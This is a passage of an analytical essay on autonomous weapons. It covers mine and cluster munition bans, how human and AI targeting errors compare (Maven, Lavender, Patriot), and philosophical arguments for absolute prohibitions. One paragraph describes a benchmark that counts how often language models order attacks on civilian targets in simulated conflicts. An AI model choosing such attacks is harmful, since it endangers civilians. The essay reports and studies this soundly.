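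The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans self-destructing mines even though, if they perform as promised, they are a huge improvement on ordinary mines. It covers every mine designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, however long the mine lasts. A soldier may still set off an explosive charge by remote control after seeing who is there. The United States asked for an exception for some of its self-destructing mines, did not get one and did not join the convention.

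Mines do not always perform as promised, which is one reason to doubt the comparison. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which would have left about 12. But the US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had found almost 2,000.

Even mines that work perfectly can be set off by a child as well as a soldier during the month they are active. They are also easy to scatter in large numbers, so an army may use far more of them than it would bury by hand. An exception for them would also have favoured rich countries. Armies that could afford only simple mines would have had to give them up while the United States kept its own, and campaigners feared that many would refuse.

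That last reason concerns whether a treaty with an exception for self-destructing mines would have got as many ordinary mines out of the ground, not how much harm a self-destructing mine does. If the campaigners were right, the total ban prevents more harm than allowing self-destructing mines would have, even though a self-destructing mine does less harm than an ordinary one. Caulkins and colleagues describe the same difference between a single choice and a policy in the case of drugs.

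Most of the argument against mines was about civilians rather than injuries to soldiers. Parks overstated this in a passage quoted by Hausman, a journalist for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*. He wrote that campaigns against mines had never suggested that wounding enemy soldiers with them was unnecessary suffering. But Coupland did suggest this, and the convention's preamble cites the rule on unnecessary suffering along with the rule of distinction.

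The United States revived the case for better mines in November 2024, when it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the convention. American officials stressed that these mines need a battery to explode and that they become inert within about two weeks at most, whereas Russia's can stay dangerous for years.

### Fewer shells, more duds

The Orkan rockets in the Martić case were cluster munitions. Against troops or vehicles spread across a field, one cluster shell can have the same effect as several ordinary ones. The US Defense Department argued in 2008 that cluster munitions could therefore do less harm to civilians and buildings during an attack than single large warheads, and that eliminating them might increase the harm to civilians.

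That may be true on the day of the attack, but some bomblets fail to explode and kill civilians later. In *Explosive remnants of war*, Herby and Nuiten (2001) describe the civilian victims of mines and unexploded bomblets as quite predictable, and point out that these munitions no longer serve any military purpose by the time they kill civilians. So there is no continuing military advantage to weigh against these deaths.

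Firing fewer shells can still leave more duds. One common American artillery shell holds 72 bomblets. Suppose it replaces five ordinary shells, and that 2% of ordinary shells and 2.35% of bomblets fail to explode. The five ordinary shells would leave an average of 0.1 duds in total (5 × 0.02), and the cluster shell would leave 1.7 (72 × 0.0235). The cluster shell may well do less damage when it lands, but it would leave about 17 times as many duds.

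In 2008 more than a hundred states agreed on the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most of these weapons. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Some artillery shells meet these conditions. Their bomblets search the ground for armoured vehicles and fire when their sensors detect one, which makes them autonomous weapons under the ICRC's broad definition. States permitted these weapons, which select their own targets, because they scatter less and leave fewer duds than the banned ones.

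The 2.35% dud rate in the calculation is an official American figure. On 7 July 2023, the day the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, it announced that it would send cluster shells to Ukraine. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said their dud rate in tests was no more than 2.35%, compared with 30 to 40% for Russian cluster munitions. None of the three countries had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

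As with the mines, results in the field may be much worse than in tests. The US Congressional Research Service reported that manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists often find 10 to 30%. A thousand shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about 1,700 duds at the Pentagon's rate and 7,200 at 10%.

The comparison with Russia would be weak even if the Pentagon's figure were exact, because Russia kept firing its own cluster shells and the American duds added to the Russian ones. A better baseline was what would have happened if Ukraine had run short of ammunition, and American officials used this argument too. They said that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that civilians would suffer badly if Russian troops overran its positions. Ukraine would also be firing on its own territory and would have to clear the duds afterwards. This argument is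 serious and doesn't depend on how bad Russian bomblets are.

### Why some bans hold and states leave others

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, examines past weapons bans to see what makes them succeed. A ban has a better chance if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate by nature, is not very effective, or does a job that other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier rules covered similar weapons, if the public cares, and if enough states commit themselves. Crootof counts the bans on crossbows, submarines and aerial bombing as failures. For autonomous weapons, Crootof finds that public concern favours a ban and the other conditions are inconclusive or unfavourable.

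Military usefulness explains much of how states treated these weapons. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because no army relied on them, and gas lost much of its value once the enemy had good masks. Mines and cluster munitions work well against a large invading army, and the states that would lose the most by giving them up, including the United States, Russia, China and India, never joined the treaties banning them.

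Since 2025, some states have left these treaties. In March of that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and in April Finland announced that it intended to withdraw too. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so.

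Ukraine's position is less clear. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and under Article 20 the withdrawal of a state at war does not take effect until the war ends.

The departing governments justified leaving by military need and Russia's conduct. They said that Russia was not bound by the treaties and was using both weapons in Ukraine, and that their own forces needed every means of deterring an invasion. They did not argue that mines were less harmful than people had thought, and they promised to go on protecting civilians. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaties.

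The withdrawals therefore tell us little about whether the bans had ignored a sound comparison. The cluster munitions ban had not. The claim about fewer shells left out deaths after the battle, and the treaty exempted the munitions that largely avoided them. Haldane's figures left out unmasked people and gases not yet invented. The comparison between blindness and death is closer than supporters of the laser ban tended to admit, but it too assumed that lasers would replace rifles. Self-destructing mines come nearest to being a less harmful weapon that states banned anyway. The best defence of that ban is that an exception would have left more ordinary mines in use.

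This history also limits the baselines that defenders of autonomous weapons can use. They sometimes point out that armies have long used mines, but the Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and about 160 states still belong to it. In those states, doing less harm than an anti-personnel mine is no better a defense than doing less harm than mustard gas. The comparison can still work with anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows, or in a country that never joined. It can also work in Finland, which left the convention in January 2026, although mines are no less dangerous than they were when Finland banned them.

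## What is known about the errors of soldiers and of autonomous weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons compare them with human soldiers more often than with mines. No treaty bans soldiers, and soldiers make many mistakes, so they seem to be a more favorable baseline for the defenders' case. But the comparison supports autonomous weapons only if they would attack the wrong people less often than soldiers do, and there is little evidence about that.

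### The claim and the denial

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in 2013 that soldiers have a "dismal record" of obeying IHL, and that robots might spare so many civilians that using them would become a moral requirement. Trabucco and Heller summarise his six reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire and gather information where a frightened soldier would shoot. Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes. It does not hate, panic or get tired. It is not prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people disregard whatever conflicts with what they expected to see. It can combine more information more quickly than a soldier can, and it can report crimes by the soldiers it works with.

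In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue more modestly that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. They give two examples of human error. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. Schmitt and Thurnher think a ban might mean giving up weapons that would do better, but their legal argument depends only on machines doing no worse than people.

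The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva, lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians. Weapons could disable themselves, commanders could have better information about where civilians are and better forecasts of a weapon's effects, automated targeting could be more accurate, and soldiers could have less need to shoot back at once in self-defence. The paper's evidence for automated targeting is mostly about guided munitions. For example, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence that guidance reduces misses, but a person had chosen the bridge, so it is little evidence of whether a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter. The point about self-defence is closer to Arkin's,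 since if a robot scouting ahead of a patrol comes under fire, nobody has to make an instant decision to save their own life.

Human Rights Watch denied the claim in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, arguing that fully autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians, or judge people's intentions. The roboticist Noel Sharkey gives three reasons for a similar view: sensors can detect that something is a human but not much else, nobody has defined a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense needed to distinguish civilians from soldiers is probably beyond computation.

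Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, object that Human Rights Watch made its prediction for all future machines, however advanced. That objection is stronger now than when they wrote. Vision software can now name thousands of kinds of object and describe what people are doing, so Sharkey's first reason is out of date. His second matters less than it did, because modern systems learn from labelled examples and do not need a coded definition of a civilian, though somebody still has to decide which people in the examples count as civilians. His third is the hardest to assess, because AI models now handle much everyday common sense, but in war people also try to deceive them. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries and have sometimes fooled soldiers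 too.

### The truck and the women cutting grass

Trabucco and Heller point out that both sides of the debate agree that the question is whether machines could obey international humanitarian law better than soldiers can, but that nobody has tried to answer it systematically. The debate is almost entirely about the limits of machines. They propose that researchers list the mental tasks a legal rule requires, measure how well soldiers and machines perform each one, estimate how far each could improve, and then identify the situations in which each does better.

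They illustrate this with two scenarios. In the first, an attacker sees a parked civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. In the second, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes without a fighters' emblem, that they are cutting grass rather than digging a position, and that their sickles are not rifles.

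Soldiers could fail at any of these steps. Trabucco and Heller cite research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure, fear of letting others down and the stress of danger impair people's performance. Tank gunners identify targets less accurately when they have to listen to orders at the same time. They also tend to classify unknown vehicles as hostile because they expect to see the enemy. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that other people were holding guns.

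The second scenario really happened in Afghanistan. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and American soldiers mistook them for men and their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

This is a powerful example but a biased test, because Trabucco and Heller chose a case in which they already knew soldiers had failed. One could equally choose a case in which software fails and a child would not. Trabucco and Heller are right that a machine doesn't get tired, and that carrying a gun doesn't make it see guns. But it may still become biased towards identifying people as enemies if most of the people in its training data are fighters. Wood's drone, which takes mops for rifles, makes much the same mistake as the soldiers in Afghanistan.

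Trabucco and Heller call their own analysis impressionistic, and conclude only that machines will eventually do better than humans in at least some situations. They accept that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. They propose letting autonomous weapons attack only kinds of target that are unquestionably lawful, which would reduce errors by limiting what the weapons can do.

### Measuring human error

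Few of the figures for human mistakes are error rates. Trabucco and Heller report that in the 1991 Gulf War friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost, or 77%. The 77% is a share of losses, not the rate at which American gunners made mistakes, and it is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight vehicles. If they had destroyed 108, the same number of American mistakes would have accounted for 20% of the losses (27 ÷ 135).

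The same caution applies to the analyst Larry Lewis's figure that misidentification by people caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. To turn this into an error rate, we would need to know how many people soldiers identified correctly, including those they decided not to shoot, whom casualty records leave out. The figure is more useful as a limit on what better recognition could achieve. A weapon that never misidentified anyone would still have left more than half of those casualties, unless it also changed how armies attacked correctly identified targets.

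Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), the monitoring group Airwars estimated that American operations in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, while the US military admitted to two. For Iraq and Syria, Airwars compared an official American report of 42 civilian deaths with credible local reports of more than 800. If a new weapon killed 20 civilians in Somalia, that would be ten times the military's count but far below Airwars's estimate. Anyone comparing a weapon with the human record should therefore specify which count they are using.

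### Testing the machines

The most direct public comparison concerns Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to find objects in images and video. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software therefore made about two and a half times as many mistakes as the soldiers overall. These figures come from military users, not a published experiment, and vision software has improved a great deal since then.

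Other figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for recognising people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. She reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures could all be correct, since the tasks and places were different, so a government could honestly quote either 80% or 10%.

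A US Air Force experiment shows how the difference can arise. Developers trained a program to find a single missile in images taken at a slant, then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right only about 25% of the time. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, was more worried by its confidence than by its accuracy, because a program that reports 90% certainty gives its user no reason to look again. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* describes a more recent US Army trial, in which soldiers spent a week training software to recognise the old vehicles they use as targets on a firing range. Success there would show that the software can find those vehicles on that range, but not that it can find tanks an enemy has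 hidden or distinguish them from tractors.

The choice of test also affects comparisons between people and machines outside the military. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of pictures with those from AI models spanning a decade. The older models' descriptions did about as well as the lowest-ranked human ones on one set of pictures, but significantly worse on another. A researcher who used only the first set could have reported that machines described pictures as well as the weakest humans.

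Tests of whether machines can recognise weapons or surrender are scarcer. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that detects and identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walk through a doorway or turnstile, but people on a battlefield do not pass a sensor one at a time. Trabucco and Heller also argue that machines will be able to recognise a white flag or raised hands, if they cannot already, though they cite no test of this.

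Identifying an object is also only part of the task. In the truck scenario, the attacker has to get four steps right. If a machine has a 95% chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all four right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The tank figures cover at most the first two steps, and the scanner covers only one of the questions about the women with sickles.

### Targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine, Somalia and Iran

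Most of the AI that armies have used to choose targets is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person decides whether to attack. Its errors are still relevant because an autonomous weapon would also need to recognize targets, but without that person.

The best-known figure from Gaza concerns Lavender, an Israeli program. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, the army approved it for general use after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct. It marked as many as 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them were not members. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants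 and described the system as a database that analysts cross-check with other sources.

The 90% is the share of people marked by Lavender who were members, according to an internal check by the army that wanted to use it. It does not include the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed the marked people at home. We also don't know how well intelligence officers would have done without the software. Much as Arkin would predict, one of Abraham's sources trusted the statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, but the source added that the machine's coldness made the killing easier.

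There is no reliable public estimate of how often autonomous weapons in Ukraine mistake civilians for soldiers, and the available figures mostly measure other things. Kateryna Bondar, who researches Ukraine's military technology, estimated in 2025 that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight raises the share that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But the operator usually chooses the target, and the estimate does not cover how often that target is a civilian. Trabucco and Heller note that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack autonomously but normally do so under human supervision, and that it is unclear whether either army has used them without it.

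*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven, an AI system, there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

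At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes alone would therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Neither number measures the effect of Maven. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and had let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven might have made things worse, or it might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. The 2018 American paper had cited this programme as a way to make commanders more aware of civilians, but the Somali figures don't support that hope.

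*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article, puts the number of American strikes in the 2026 war in Iran at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. That leaves hardly any strikes without AI to compare them with in the same war. For *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike on a school in Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A single disaster may show how a system fails, but not how often, and an army could have hit a school without any AI.

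### The same accuracy in two places

Suppose that a soldier and a machine each correctly identify 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, and shoot everyone they identify as a fighter. The soldier defends a trench line where most of the people approaching are fighters, and the machine patrols a town where most people are civilians. Each sees 1,000 people.

| Who and where | Fighters seen | Civilians seen | Fighters shot | Civilians shot |
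|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier at the trench line | 900 | 100 | 855 | 5 |
| Machine in the town | 100 | 900 | 95 | 45 |

The machine shoots nine times as many civilians as the soldier, although it is just as good at telling them from fighters. If the two swapped places, the soldier would seem nine times as dangerous. Results from different places depend on the places as well as the weapons, as with Wood's drone in the command centre and in the street. Armies mostly use autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, so the record of these weapons will look better than that of infantry in a city.

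Overall accuracy can also mislead. In the town, where 90% of people are civilians, a machine that never fired would be 90% accurate. A useful test must therefore report errors about civilians and errors about fighters separately. Designers can often reduce errors about civilians, while accepting more errors about fighters, by making the weapon fire only when its confidence is very high. The ability to hold fire may be the machines' best advantage, since nobody dies if a robot waits too long and the enemy destroys it.

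A weapon that rarely makes errors can still kill friendly forces when nearly everything it detects is friendly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which Schmitt and Thurnher class as autonomous weapons under human supervision, shot down a British Tornado and an American Hornet, killing three airmen. In 2005 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. The batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The panel explained that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen eventually.

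### Shared errors and faster strikes

Two forces with the same average error rate can also fail in very different patterns. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 10% chance of making a fatal mistake on any given day, they will make about ten mistakes a day. Suppose instead that 100 copies of a machine work perfectly except in snow, when they all fail, and that it snows one day in ten. They also average ten mistakes a day, but they make 100 on each snowy day and none on the others.

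A commander may notice the soldiers' mistakes in the first few days and change their orders. The machines may give no warning, and a short trial in good weather would not reveal the fault. Engineers who discover it can correct it in every copy, whereas an army has to train each new soldier. But an enemy who finds the fault first can exploit it against all the machines. Which pattern is worse depends mainly on how quickly someone notices the failure and whether they can stop the machines.

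Such a failure does more harm when strikes are faster. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. More strikes can increase total harm even if each is safer, as the break-even calculation for replacing an old weapon showed. A faster pace also leaves less time to learn from a mistake before making another.

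*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests language models in simulated conflicts. It counts the average number of attacks on purely civilian targets per simulation, over 30 simulations for each model. A model that orders many attacks can therefore do badly even if only a small share of them hit civilian targets, though simulations are a poor guide to how many attacks an army would really make.

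### Which soldier should be the baseline?

Arkin mostly compares machines with the average soldier, who is tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. This is the right baseline if a machine would replace ordinary infantry in ordinary conditions, but a poor one for a raid that an army would otherwise give to its best-trained troops. On such a raid, a machine that made fewer mistakes than the average soldier but more than those troops would increase civilian harm. The 84% in the tank comparison came from people looking at images, and a gunner under fire might have done much worse.

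The more demanding comparison is with a soldier who has the same sensors and software. Many of the benefits described in the 2018 American paper do not require the machine to decide anything. A system of microphones can locate incoming gunfire in less than a second, and planning software can estimate the damage from a bomb, while a person still chooses whether to fire. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, people can check and confirm the labels that Maven's AI gives to objects. If a soldier with such tools is available and would make fewer mistakes than the autonomous weapon, the rule on precautions may require a commander to use the soldier instead.

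However, people working with software do not always do better than either would alone. The crew of the *Vincennes* came to believe something different from what the ship's computers correctly showed. The Patriots' computers made mistakes, and the Defense Science Board panel found that the Army had trained operators to trust them. In Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, the software's correct detection of the vehicle led to an attack on three civilians.

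How well the team performs also depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose software wrongly marks 10 of 100 civilians as fighters, and a soldier without software would wrongly mark five. A careful reviewer who catches eight of the software's ten errors leaves two, fewer than either the software or the soldier alone. A hurried reviewer who catches only one leaves nine, almost as many as the software alone and more than the soldier alone. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared targeting would outpace people's ability to check it. An army that hurries its reviewers can make autonomous weapons look good by comparison, even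 though giving the reviewers more time might save more civilians than replacing them.

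## The case for absolute prohibitions and the replies to it

Error rates matter only if a low enough rate could make an autonomous weapon acceptable. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, doubted in 2013 that it could. He wrote that letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives on average, and that in that case no level of technical skill could justify using them.

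A more practical defence of a ban is that armies will do less harm under a flat prohibition than if they judge each case for themselves. Evidence that a drone kills fewer civilians than a bomb counts against a ban defended this way, though it may not be enough to defeat it. The same evidence does not answer the objection that using the drone wrongs the people it kills.

### Acts that wrong their victims

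*War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), which dates from the Vietnam War, is the best-known defence of absolute limits in war. It contrasts utilitarianism, which is mainly concerned with what will happen, with absolutism, which is mainly concerned with what one is doing. An absolutist may try to do as much good as possible, but never by murder, which for Nagel means deliberately killing harmless people such as civilians, prisoners and medics.

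Nagel draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree after he had ordered the atomic bombings. Anscombe pointed out that Truman did not invent the policy of killing civilians in large numbers, and Nagel adds that some conventional raids killed more civilians than the atomic bombs did. Historians would now dispute this for the raids on Germany, though the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb killed on the day it was dropped. Truman's defenders could argue that the new bomb was no worse than existing practice, but Anscombe and Nagel think the conventional raids on civilians were murder too.

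An absolute prohibition can only forbid doing certain things to people. It can't forbid every act that leads to an innocent person's death, because sometimes innocent people will die whatever one does. A doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients has not killed the other. On Nagel's view, people must never commit murder, but they don't have to do whatever it takes to prevent it. He doesn't claim that murder is the worst thing that can happen, since one murder would then be justified if it prevented several.

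Nagel argues that hostility is a relation between people, so something about a person has to justify attacking them. Machine-gunning a soldier who is throwing grenades at you meets this condition, but machine-gunning his wife and children to distract him does not, even if it works. Nagel tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone left behind on a sinking ship that the others had to come first, but nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its victims by saying that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender.

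Wood's commander could truthfully tell each secretary that the drone gives them a better chance of surviving than the bomb, and each would presumably choose the drone. This passes the test only if the commander would otherwise have dropped the bomb and had the right to do so. Nagel could also object that it is the wrong kind of justification, because it has nothing to do with the secretary as a target, and a person holding a mop threatens nobody.

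But Nagel's view does not much help anyone who wants to keep the bomb. He considers an air attack on a village of a hundred people, about twenty of them guerrillas. Under the Catholic doctrine of double effect, it may be permissible to cause a death as a foreseen side effect even if causing it deliberately would be wrong. The pilot could therefore call the villagers' deaths a side effect of bombing the area where the guerrillas are. Nagel thinks this defence depends too much on how one describes the act, and that the pilot clearly slaughters the villagers. Most people in the command centre are soldiers, which makes it a better target than the village, but someone who reasons like Nagel might still reject both weapons. An absolutist who wants to allow the bomb and forbid the drone needs some further objection to the drone.

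### When the stakes are high enough

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, ask why absolutists would forbid one murder that would prevent five others if murder is so terrible. Nagel admits that absolutism is paradoxical, because it can forbid the lesser of two evils when there is no third option. But he rejects the charge that absolutists only want to keep their hands clean, a charge that resembles Glover's complaint about the visitor who refuses to shoot one captive. Nagel replies that murder could not dirty anyone's hands unless it was already wrong for some other reason. He is right, but his reply only refutes a bad explanation of the prohibition. It does not explain why the prohibition should outweigh the deaths of the twenty captives who die if the visitor refuses.

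Nagel's absolutism also has a limit. He thinks people should respect the restrictions unless the reasons for violating them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". When the reasons are that strong, obeying the restrictions may be impossible, but violating them is still not all right. He thinks a person may sometimes have no innocent course of action.

Threshold deontologists, among them the legal philosopher Michael Moore, hold that a prohibition applies regardless of the consequences until the stakes reach some threshold, past which the act is permissible. If the threshold for killing one innocent person is 1,000 lives, one must let 999 people die but may kill to save 1,000. Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any such number is arbitrary. Defenders can answer that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between childhood and adulthood, and that a vague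 boundary can still separate clear cases. This answer seems adequate for clear cases, but it doesn't help a leader who has to decide a borderline one.

Accepting a threshold does little to help the comparative argument. The drone in the command centre shoots four civilians and saves four whom the bomb would have killed. If the prohibition covers this use of the drone, and yields only when something like a thousand lives are at stake, saving four lives is far from enough to override it.

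An army might reply that it will use drones throughout the war and save 10,000 civilians. If the drones save four civilians per attack, that would take 2,500 attacks, in which they would also shoot 10,000 civilians. However long the war lasted, they would still save only one person for each person they shot. The army could claim to have reached the threshold only if the few lives saved in each attack can be added together and treated as a single emergency, which is hard to accept if each attack wrongs different people.

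### Dignity and the decision to kill

Many opponents of autonomous weapons also object to how the drone makes the decision to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argues that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process. On his view, a person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. This requirement would protect enemy soldiers as well as secretaries.

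Asaro thinks a human who presses the button must also have training, good information, time to think and responsibility for the result. An untrained operator who approves a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. A defender of autonomous weapons might argue for them on the grounds that software could easily match such an operator. Asaro replies that the standard should not be lowered just because people can be made to decide as badly as machines.

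Heyns expressed the objection in terms of dignity. In his view, using software to select a person to kill treats that person as a piece of data and leaves them no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. Robert Sparrow, in "Robots and Respect" (2016), tries to ground this idea more firmly in the kind of relation Nagel described. Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in some restricted settings. But he argues that even enemies owe each other a minimal respect, which requires one person to engage with another's humanity before killing them, and that nobody does this when a robot does the killing.

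But one can equally say that the commander does the killing and the robot is a tool. Sparrow accepts that, on this description, whether the weapon shows disrespect depends largely on convention, perhaps as customs determine what counts as insulting a corpse. He still thinks this is enough for a ban. However, conventions change, and an objection based on them might fade as people got used to the weapons. Wood's claim that machines only execute processes also counts against the stronger version of Sparrow's argument, though it implies that the commander is more directly responsible for anyone the drone shoots.

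Kevin Jon Heller criticises the dignity objection in "The Concept of 'The Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons" (2023). He argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does not give in to hatred or fear. Psychological research suggests that no such soldier exists. Real soldiers have biases they don't notice and may act with very little thought under fire. If dignity requires the killer to consider the victim's life before killing, many ordinary killings in war violate it too.

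Heller's reply works well against anyone who thinks soldiers usually respect the people they kill. It is weaker against Asaro, who is describing what a killer owes the victim. Soldiers can owe this even if they often fail to provide it, just as defendants have a right to a hearing even though some judges decide cases carelessly.

Artillery is a more serious problem for the dignity argument. Gunners who fire at map coordinates twenty kilometres away do not consider any of the individuals they will kill, and soldiers who lay a mine may be asleep when it goes off. Death from a shell splinter is not obviously dignified either. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 that the case against them should not rest on dignity alone, partly because other weapons also violate it.

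Someone who holds the dignity view could consistently accept that shelling is wrong too, but that would rule out most of modern warfare. A less drastic reply is that an artillery commander at least chooses a particular trench at a particular hour, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know who will die, or when or where. This distinguishes a shell from a drone that spends a day searching a whole district for targets, but hardly from Wood's drone, because Wood's commander has chosen the building and the time and knows roughly who is inside.

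### Deaths that nobody chose

In an earlier article, "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who would be responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system could make bad choices. The commander did not choose these victims and could not have predicted the attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but cannot be held fully responsible for them. He argues that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them.

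The obvious reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. A commander who releases a weapon knowing its faults is answerable for taking that risk, as the owner of a dangerous dog is for letting it loose. This applies easily to Wood's example, where the commander knows that the drone mistakes mops for rifles. A state could also compensate victims without anyone having to prove fault. But serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or recklessness, so a commander who reasonably trusted a weapon that then failed unforeseeably may not be guilty of any crime.

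The same can happen with ordinary weapons. A guided bomb with a hidden defect may hit a school without anyone being to blame. A human decision does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible either. The US Navy punished nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his time in command. Anyone who compares autonomous weapons with soldiers should therefore use armies' actual, unimpressive record of holding soldiers responsible.

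Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake and courts could hold someone responsible for each death, while a machine would kill five and nobody would be responsible. If responsibility matters because it makes armies careful, the machine is better unless the lack of responsibility eventually leads to more than five additional deaths. If responsibility is something we owe to the dead, as Sparrow thinks, saving five lives does not remove that obligation. Many people would still hesitate to let five more civilians die so that someone can be held responsible.

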